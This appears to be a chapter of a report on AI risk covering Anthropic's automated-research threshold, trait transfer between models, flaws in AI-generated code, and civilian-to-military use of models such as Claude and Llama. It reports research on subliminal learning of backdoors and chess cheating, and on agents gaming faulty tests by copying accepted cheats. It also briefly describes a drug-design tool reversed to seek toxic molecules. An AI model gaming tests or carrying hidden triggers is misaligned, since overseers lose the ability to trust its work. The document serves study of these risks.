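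Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's position at the time was that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, but the company called a figure above two plausible. Brinsa reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in either number, so "about twice" would have been much more informative than "not yet twice".

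In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by then. METR also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. Cotra went further on 6 November, writing that, on a reading of METR's assessment and the company's policy, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

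At about the same time, Anthropic was changing its position in the prospectus for its planned sale of shares. In an amended version, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in a second amendment, on 10 November, it wrote that it had done so. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. On 9 November, in its technical report on Claude Mythos 5.2, the company had written that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the technical report's is about a single model and the prospectus's is about the direction of the company's research.

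Anthropic and its critics now largely agree that it has met the threshold, but they differ over when it did and whether existing models are enough. The policy's wording makes this hard to settle. METR compared recent progress with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If an index had usually risen by 10 points a year but had once sustained 13, a recent rise of 19 points would be 1.9 times the usual rate but only about 1.5 times the fastest sustained rate. The word "expect" in the policy also allows Anthropic to declare the threshold met before any measurement confirms it, which is sensible for an early warning but leaves outsiders with even less to check.

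Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the policy, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive.

### What outsiders would need to see

The most useful missing information is when staff got access to each unreleased model and how well it performed. A model may help build its successor for months before the public hears of it, so launch dates can make steady progress look like a sudden jump or hide an acceleration. METR saw the access dates and scores. To show whether the faster pace lasts, Anthropic would have to keep supplying them, along with results from new tests that its best models still often fail. Some of those tests should be open-ended, since the present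 evidence comes mostly from tasks that are easy to mark.

Outsiders would also need figures for each stage, such as choosing experiments, running them and reviewing the results. If AI kept making some stages faster while the others stayed the same and overall progress slowed, Amdahl's law would be the better guide. If AI began to speed up the slow stages too, an explosion would become more likely. Outsiders could use records of hiring and staff time to check whether people were moving into new kinds of work, as the expanding pie predicts. The important sign of a fizzle would be that new models stopped improving even on tests where scores could still rise a lot.

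Experiments would show better than polls how much of the acceleration AI has caused. Anthropic could assign comparable projects at random to teams with its newest model and teams with one from a year earlier, then compare what they achieved. It would also have to disclose how much computing power each team used, because a team that can run twice as many experiments may make faster progress for that reason alone. Such trials would be expensive, and a company racing its rivals may not want to deny half of its teams the best tools, but even a few small trials would be more useful than another survey.

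Forecasts would be easier to judge if companies recorded them in advance. METR saw Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's results but could not publish the details. Anthropic could give such forecasts to an outside body before training begins and let it publish them once the model is on sale, when they would be less useful to competitors. Similar data from OpenAI and Google DeepMind would help explain why METR's estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when it included other developers' models.

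Some of this would reveal valuable secrets, so the public may never see all of it. An independent evaluator could see it in confidence, and both Amodei and Altman have supported giving evaluators this kind of access. But METR had to work with what Anthropic agreed to provide, and it acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would at least let someone other than Anthropic decide who can read it.

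## Traits that pass from a model to what it makes

When models help to build their successors, a fault in one model may end up in the next. A trait, meaning a habit, skill or weakness, can spread by four routes. Someone can copy a model's weights, train another model on text it wrote, run code it wrote, or let other agents see its work. The routes differ in which traits they pass on, what can block the transfer and whether an inspector would notice it.

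### Copied weights

An exact copy of a model's weights has all of the original's traits. But many people who download an open-weight model change it. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples, or store its weights less precisely to save memory. The result is a derivative model, which others can modify in turn.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public collection. Many entries name the model they came from, so the researchers could draw family trees. IBM's Granite 3.1, for example, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Eighteen came directly from IBM's model, and only two of those had descendants of their own. Some other trees were nearly 40 generations deep.

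The licence changed in 15% of the 320,065 recorded steps from parent model to derivative, or about 48,000 cases, and usually became less restrictive. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such provisions. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of being sued.

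A derivative's model card, the document that describes a model's uses and risks, was also about half as long as its parent's on average. About 30% of derivatives had a card with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Someone who downloads a distant descendant may therefore learn little about the original model's restrictions or known weaknesses.

The study compared labels and documents, not behaviour, so whether a model kept its parent's licence doesn't show whether it refuses the same requests. The study also missed any derivative whose maker didn't name the parent. Even so, family trees are useful for inspection, because someone who finds a fault in a base model can look up which descendants to test. Inspectors have to run a model to find such a fault, because nobody can find it by reading billions of weights. Further training can remove inherited safeguards as well as inherited faults.

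### Training data written by a model

Developers often train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, in a process called distillation. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues found that the student can pick up the teacher's bad habits even after every trace of them has been removed from the data. They called this effect "subliminal learning".

Researchers told GPT-4.1, the teacher, that it loved owls and asked it to continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything but numbers, then trained another copy of GPT-4.1, the student, on the rest without telling it about owls. According to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for students of a neutral teacher. Another student, also trained on filtered data, recommended eliminating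 humanity.

More complicated traits can also pass this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. Its student, trained only on numbers, answered in French 23.5% of the time when the request contained such a name and never when it contained a man's name. This is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, so ordinary tests could easily miss it. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at chess, for example by overwriting the board. Its student, again trained only on numbers, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training.

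In both experiments, the student learned from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token, which contain more information than the finished text. A company has these probabilities for its own models but may not have them for a rival's. Dubiński and colleagues also found that a useful skill could pass through ordinary text. After a student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions, its accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8%, compared with the teacher's 95.2%.

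### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains part of the effect. It treats the trait as a small shift in the teacher's weights, which also slightly changes the numbers the teacher writes. Suppose a student starts from the weights that the teacher had before the shift and takes one small training step towards writing the same numbers. If training reduces the squared difference between their outputs, then approximately:

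student's change · teacher's change = step size × (change in the teacher's outputs)²

The dot means multiplying the two changes weight by weight and adding the results. A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the data are about.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights. Training it to love owls raises them by 3 and 1, and the numbers it writes depend on their sum, which rises by 4. With a step size of 0.1, the student raises each weight by 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. The left side is 0.4 × 3 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6, and the right side is 0.1 × 4² = 1.6. The student has moved partly in the owl-loving direction without any data about owls. In a model with a different starting point, the same weights may have different effects, so matching the numbers does not necessarily transfer the trait.

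*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) explains that the theorem guarantees only the first step of training, while real training takes thousands. The theorem also assumes that the teacher's weights have changed, but the owl-loving teacher was only given an instruction. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) suggests that the instruction pushes the teacher's internal activity in a fixed direction and that the student learns a similar push.

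*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests what happens after the first training step. The experiment used a small network with ten outputs for the digits 0 to 9 and three outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise handwritten digits. The student started from the same weights and learned only to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs on images of random noise. It could then recognise 55% of handwritten digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. When the researchers removed the part of each training step that pointed towards recognising digits, the student's accuracy fell to 10%, but it matched the meaningless outputs as well as before. This would be a good way to block a trait, but a developer would have to know which trait to look for.

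### How fragile is subliminal learning?

Researchers disagree about how often subliminal learning would occur in practice. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attributed it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by freezing the original weights and training a small add-on, or adapter. In their experiments, medium-sized adapters passed on the trait best, and the effect disappeared when fine-tuning updated all the student's weights.

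Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced part of this result to using the same learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps, for every adapter. When they tuned the rate separately for each adapter, the smallest ones passed on the trait most strongly. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student whose weights were all trained. With 500,000 sequences, however, the trait passed strongly to both kinds of student. The effect therefore doesn't require LoRA, and a developer who trains all the weights on a lot of data cannot assume that the student is safe.

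Nief and colleagues also found that the trait could depend on the instruction a model gets before each conversation. One student that had learned a preference for wolves named them 50.4% of the time under the instruction used in training, but only 12.9% of the time with no instruction, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. An inspector who tested that student without the instruction could easily have missed the trait.

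The most practical protection is to build the teacher and student on different base models. Cloud and colleagues found no transfer of the owl preference between GPT-4.1 and a Qwen model, though Feng and colleagues have since found weak transfer between some different models. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text also destroys the signal. Paraphrasing may be a reasonable precaution for ordinary prose, but shuffling a program's code would stop it from running.

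Filtering is less reliable. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* reports that removing bad examples from Gemini's fine-tuning data often works "surprisingly poorly". The traits it studied included confusion about the date and a tendency to blackmail in a highly contrived test. Inspecting the student may work better than reading its data. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify a hidden trait from how fine-tuning changed the student's weights. This method requires the original model for comparison, but not the training data.

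A model can pass on a trait to a student model without writing any of the student's training data. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the student trained on its own outputs and a judge model only scored them, but the student still picked up the judge's hidden preference. The researchers did not detect any transfer when the judge and student were built on different models. This matters for successor models such as GPT-6 Astra, which other models helped to supervise. There is no evidence that Astra picked up a trait in this way, but using an unrelated model as a judge would lower the risk.

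### Generated code

Code can carry a weakness into many products without any hidden signal. Lovable builds web applications from plain-language requests. Palmer (2025) explains in *Statement on CVE-2025-48757* that these applications ran mostly in the visitor's browser and relied on outside services to store their data. The database therefore needed rules about which rows each visitor could read or change, so that a customer of an online shop, for example, would see only their own orders.

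In many applications these rules were missing or did not work. An attacker could send a request straight to the database and read other people's personal data without logging in. Palmer's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025) attributes the problem to insufficient default rules and reports that attackers could also insert false data into some applications. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's catalogue of software flaws, rates the problem's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

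The flaw exposed more than 170 applications, according to Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-23236 · Lovable · Lovable* (2025). Social media posts collected on Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* give the figure as 170 of 1,645 applications scanned, or about 10%. According to one post, Lovable's own security scanner checked whether the rules existed but not whether they worked. These posts are weak evidence, but the mistake is plausible.

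Lovable disputes the flaw. NVD's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail*, the US government's record of it, notes the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their application's data. That may matter in a lawsuit, but it is a poor safeguard. Someone who uses Lovable because they cannot program is unlikely to know that the rules exist, but an inspector could easily find the flaw by requesting another user's data without logging in.

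Studies suggest that security flaws are common in AI-generated code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests, and newer and larger models did no better. In another study, of 7,703 GitHub files credited to AI tools, 12.1% of the Python files had at least one detectable weakness. The two percentages measure different things, and neither shows that people would have written safer code. Both studies cover models older than the best ones available in December 2026.

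The number of known cases is much smaller. By 20 March 2026, researchers at Georgia Tech had traced 74 publicly catalogued flaws to AI coding tools, according to *VibeGuard* (2026). This is surely an undercount, since finished code doesn't always show which tool wrote it. *VibeGuard* also describes a leak from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Every line of the application was correct, but the settings for packaging it contained a mistake, which reviewers who read only the program would have missed.

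Such flaws matter more as AI writes more code. By early 2026, AI was generating about half of Google's new code, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026). *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) finds that most defences are still designed for assistants that only make suggestions, although agents now run commands and put applications online.

### Agents that copy one another

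Agents can also pick up a habit from other agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade any special treatment of the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the problem. A cheating agent might write code that recognised the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass.

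When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' code, which an automatic check labelled "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the instructions stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests.

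The rows below come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat | 76% |
| An unlabelled cheat and one warning from an honest agent | 15% |
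| An unlabelled cheat and two warnings | 2.5% |
| An accepted cheat and one warning | 82% |

The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. The record seems to have given them a method that passed the test and, when the label was "accepted", a sign that the method was allowed. Rejecting a cheat removes that sign, but later agents can still see the method. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests and ensuring that warnings arrive before acceptance. Deleting rejected cheats from the record might also help, but Vaid did not test this.

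Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours and no code was labelled as accepted. Vaid planted one cheater in each network. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The habit of cheating could last beyond the original task. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated, compared with 32% of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new agent for each task may therefore block much of the spread.

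Most of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The tasks were also unusual because honest work could never pass. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats much more often than an OpenAI model, so one good result does not show that a model is safe in every team.

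### One shared flaw or many separate ones

Algorithmic monoculture means that many people or organisations rely on the same algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, studied employers who rank job applicants. If they all use the same algorithm, an applicant it wrongly marks down has no second chance with another employer. They showed that employers as a group can end up with worse hires even when the algorithm is more accurate than any one employer's own judgement.

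Suppose 100 hospitals each use a scheduling program with a 5% chance of a serious fault. On average, five hospitals will have the fault, whether the programs are independent or identical. If the programs are independent, the chance that 20 or more hospitals have it is less than one in a million. If they are identical, there is a 5% chance that all 100 do. In that case, hospitals could not send patients to unaffected neighbours, as they could if only five had the fault.

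A shared flaw also makes attacks more profitable. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a different program, finding a way into one program costs a thief $50,000, and each hospital is worth $1,000 to him. Attacking the programs separately loses money, but if they share a flaw, a single method that works on all of them brings in $100,000.

The danger of monoculture depends on the setting. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much a hiring market can lose when everyone follows the same advice, and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. This is weak evidence about software, where attackers look for a flaw they can use many times.

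Safeguards and fixes can spread by the same routes as faults. By correcting a default, Lovable can make every later application safer. A base model that refuses dangerous requests gives models derived from it a better starting point, and a student model may pick up good traits from its teacher as well as bad ones. In Vaid's networks, warnings from honest agents held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without them.

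However, partial inheritance weakens a safeguard more than it weakens a fault. The student that learned to count letters closed only about half the gap between its original score and its teacher's. If a safeguard worked only half the time, an attacker could easily defeat it by trying again. But a backdoor that works on 23.5% of attempts is already useful to an attacker, who would have about a 93% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries.

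Retraining a teacher model to fix a flaw does not fix the students it has already trained or the programs it has already written. Somebody has to find each copy and persuade its owner to update it, which is harder when the documentation no longer shows where the copy came from.

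## Settings and permissions between civilian and military use

A model can also move from civilian to military use without any change to its weights. Someone can switch it from summarising customer complaints to summarising intercepted messages by changing an instruction, a numerical setting or a clause in a contract. Hickey (2024) argues in *The GPT Dilemma* that general models are easy to convert in this way, which makes it hard for one government to tell whether another's AI is meant for civilian or military use. Much of the control over military use therefore depends on who can change the settings and who has permission to use the model.

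### A drug-design tool in reverse

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Fabio Urbina and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment that an American drug company ran while preparing a talk for a Swiss conference on new chemical and biological threats. The company's software proposed molecules and scored them, adding points for a useful medical effect and subtracting points for predicted toxicity. The researchers changed the scoring to reward toxicity. In under six hours, the software listed about 40,000 molecules that met the new criteria. Some were known chemical weapons, and the software predicted that some of the unfamiliar ones would be even more toxic.

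Urbina and colleagues made none of the molecules their software predicted. Turning the predictions into a weapon would be difficult, because governments control many of the ingredients and the work takes skill and equipment. But changing the software to seek toxicity took little effort, since it already had to predict toxicity in order to avoid it. The researchers admitted that they had worked in the field for years without thinking of this kind of misuse.

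### What changes and what usually stays

| Part of the system | When a civilian model enters military service | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | Often changes, because military contracts allow more | Developer and customer |
| Refusals | Can change, usually through further training | Developer, or anyone with the weights |
| Monitoring | Often changes, and the developer may no longer see the prompts | Developer and customer |
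| Instructions | Change easily | Whoever builds or runs the application |
| Confidence thresholds | Change easily | Whoever builds or runs the application |
| Approval steps | Change with military orders | The armed forces |
| Training data | Mostly stays | Developer, by training again |
| Learned habits | Mostly stay, though further training can shift some | Developer, or anyone with the weights |

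Claude is the best-documented case, because Anthropic and the US government went to court over it. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes Claude Gov, a version Anthropic has supplied for national security work since March 2025. Ordinary Claude has monitoring software that can intervene when it detects a harmful request, but in Claude Gov the monitor only gives each prompt a risk score, which Anthropic cannot see. The military usage policy allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the military used the model.

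Refusals are different because they come from the model's training. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic and its partners then adjusted the service to suit the agency's work. A refusal that makes sense for an anonymous member of the public can get in the way of people whose job is to study diseases, so government customers have good reasons to want different settings.

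A model's habits are harder to adjust than its settings, partly because nobody may know about them. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which language models made decisions for the countries involved. Meta's Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Google's Gemini 2.5. The models also accepted more harm to civilians as the crises went on. These were older models that hadn't been adapted for military use, so the figures can't predict what a military version would do. But they suggest that replacing one model with another could change the advice a commander gets, even if every setting stayed the same.

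### Lowering a threshold

A detection system typically gives each object a confidence score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Suppose a system examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 10 are missile launchers. The figures below are invented.

| Threshold | Launchers found | Other vehicles flagged | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 9,990 (0.1%) | 38% |
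| 0.7 | 9 of 10 | 200 of 9,990 (2%) | 4% |

Lowering the threshold finds three more launchers and adds 190 false alarms. The share of correct alerts is:

launchers found / (launchers found + other vehicles flagged)

At the lower threshold this is 9/(9 + 200), or about 4%. The figure is low because the 2% false alarm rate applies to almost a thousand times as many vehicles as the hit rate does.

An ordinary test could easily hide the problem. If the developer tested the same system on 500 launchers and 500 other vehicles, the lower threshold would produce 450 correct alerts and 10 false ones, so 98% of alerts would be correct. That share would be lower in the field, even with the same error rates, because launchers would be much rarer there.

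The best threshold also depends on what follows an alert. Accepting 200 false alarms to find three more launchers may be reasonable if an alert only sends a drone to take another picture, but not if it puts a vehicle on a list for attack. An army could take over a threshold that suited civilian search and rescue, where missing someone is the worse mistake, and use it where a false alarm could kill people.

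### Llama in two armies

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early Llama model for military use. They had trained it further on about 100,000 records of military dialogue so it could process intelligence and answer operational questions. Reuters could not confirm how capable the resulting model was, and there was no public evidence that Chinese forces had used it in the field.

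Meta's policy prohibited military uses of Llama. The company said the Chinese work was unauthorised, and that one outdated American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. Meta may have been right about the model's importance, but it had little power to enforce the prohibition. The researchers already had the weights, so Meta could not take them back or see how the new model was being used.

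Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. According to Drinkall, Scale AI had already adapted Llama 3 into Defense Llama, which helps with planning and with analysing adversaries, and OpenAI and Google dropped their own bans on military use at around the same time. Meta's permission mattered to American contractors, who could lose business or be sued if they broke the licence, but it made little difference to a foreign army that Meta could not hold to the licence.

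### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked the company to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Amodei, its chief executive, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare. The company also thought AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

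On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree or be declared a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security rather than as a threat to it. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products. Some, including the military, had six months to stop.

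Hegseth used two laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company challenged him in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations and found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority considered the designation reasonable and rejected the claim of retaliation.

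Supporters of the Pentagon think an elected government should decide how its army uses a tool it has bought. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Pentagon officials also said Anthropic had suggested they could call the company for permission, in real time, if they needed an exception. That would be a poor way to run an urgent operation. But Anthropic offered to help the department move to another supplier, and nobody disputes that the Pentagon is free to choose one. The case is about whether the Pentagon could also impose a much broader penalty.

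The judges also disagreed about the technical danger. The Pentagon had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Lin found that the company could not do so, because an installed model does not change and Anthropic cannot reach it. The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A refusal learned in training could stop a model in the middle of a mission, though a contract could not. This risk exists with any language model that its developer has trained to refuse requests. Testing could reduce it, and the Pentagon already tests each version of Claude before using it.

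Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

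The Pentagon has stopped using Claude. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* ("Pentagon and Anthropic in conflict: Claude removed") (정, 2026), citing the BBC, reports that the department had planned to finish removing it by the end of August but took until October because Claude was part of so many systems. The department was therefore slow to switch, but not locked in. It now relies more on OpenAI, Google and xAI. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes some of the new models as "military-tuned".

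### Maven and the Minab school strike

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order to stop using Claude. American forces planned their strikes with the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. In the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, explains that Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into a single picture of the battlefield. It also identified the unit best placed to strike a target and suggested how. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Maven helped American and Israeli forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month.

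On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit a primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, according to a reconstruction by the Associated Press (2026). A UN mission counted 157 deaths, and most other counts are between 150 and 175. Most of the dead were children. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. An Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, cited by Air Force Times, found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

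Information about the US military's errors comes mainly from officials who spoke anonymously about an unpublished inquiry. Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* ("Pentagon investigators: American errors led to the strike on an Iranian primary school"; CCTV, 2026), a Chinese state broadcaster's summary of American reports, gives more detail. Officials said the site was still listed as a military facility, although an analyst had noticed its change of use in 2019 and recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. They also said some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated information.

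Officials disagree about how much to blame the software. The headline of Erfan (2026), *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, is misleading, because the Bloomberg investigation it summarises lists over-reliance on AI alongside flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people. Semafor adds that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

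Palantir says it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. According to The Next Web, Amodei said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. His answer is consistent with the court's finding that Anthropic cannot see how the military uses its model. But it also means Anthropic could not investigate a possible failure of its own product.

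Claude's role is still unclear. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude was part of Maven and suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, but the New York Times (2026) reported in March that Claude helps to identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. At least one other language model was involved in the war. Akram-Boshar (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* that the administration told a court it had used xAI's Grok to enable strikes.

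Maven's role in the choice of the school is also uncertain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general who was not involved, believes that a person made the final decision. The public does not know how long anyone spent reviewing this target, or whether anyone asked for a comparison with newer images. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

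If the officials' account is correct, the school could end up on the target list without any model malfunctioning. The label "military facility" worked like a default, because it stayed until somebody changed it. The analyst who knew the label was wrong could not change it in the right place, and the people who used Maven assumed that the software would check. A better model might have found the school's website, but only if someone had given it access and told it to look.

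### The predictability problem

Mariarosaria Taddeo and colleagues, in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security* (2022), define the predictability of an AI system as the extent to which one can say what it will do. Their "predictability problem" covers correct results as well as mistakes, since a commander needs to know in advance how a system will behave even when it behaves well. Its causes include the system's data and design, the conditions in which people use it, and how they work with it. An army could therefore test a model thoroughly and still fail to predict what the model and its operators would do together.

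The reports about Minab fit this account well. A test of Maven might have shown that it displayed the database correctly without revealing that some users expected it to correct the database. The problem also came up when the appeals court heard Anthropic's case. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao calling the model "a fundamental black box". The government had conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other AI models, so replacing Claude would not solve the problem.

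The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thinks armies should avoid commercial models for such work. In *Mind the Gap*, Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker (2024) argue that governments have focused on whether AI could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and neglected its present use in surveillance and targeting. Commercial models learn from large amounts of personal data, which could help an adversary identify and track people. An army that builds on such a model also gives attackers new ways to compromise its systems, for example by corrupting public text the model will learn from. The researchers conclude that it may be necessary to keep military AI and personal data separate from commercial models.

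Separation would address the part of a system that is hardest to change, because new instructions and contracts cannot remove what a model has learned from its training data. The Llama case also supports the concern that commercial models can strengthen a rival's army. However, few governments could train a leading model of their own, and a weaker model might make more mistakes. Separation would also not have corrected an old label in a military database.

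### Testing, training and human approval

Defenders of military AI reply that armies already manage dangerous and imperfect equipment by testing it, training the people who use it and requiring a person to approve its use. It helps that an installed copy of Claude does not change, so the version in service is the one that passed the tests. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version with prompts that imitate real work and compare its answers with people's.

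AI can also correct human weaknesses. A tired analyst may overlook a launcher in the thousandth image of the day, while software processes every image the same way. O'Connor quotes former officials who think that the AI systems in Iran largely worked as intended and that people may have been unable to keep up.

Human approval helps only if the reviewers have time to check each alert. In the missile launcher example, suppose each check takes ten minutes. The higher threshold produces 16 alerts, which take under three hours to check, and the lower one produces 209, which take about 35 hours. Even if reviewers approve every real launcher and reject 90% of the false alarms, the lower threshold leaves 20 ordinary vehicles on the list with the 9 launchers. If they hurry and reject only half of the false alarms, 100 ordinary vehicles remain.

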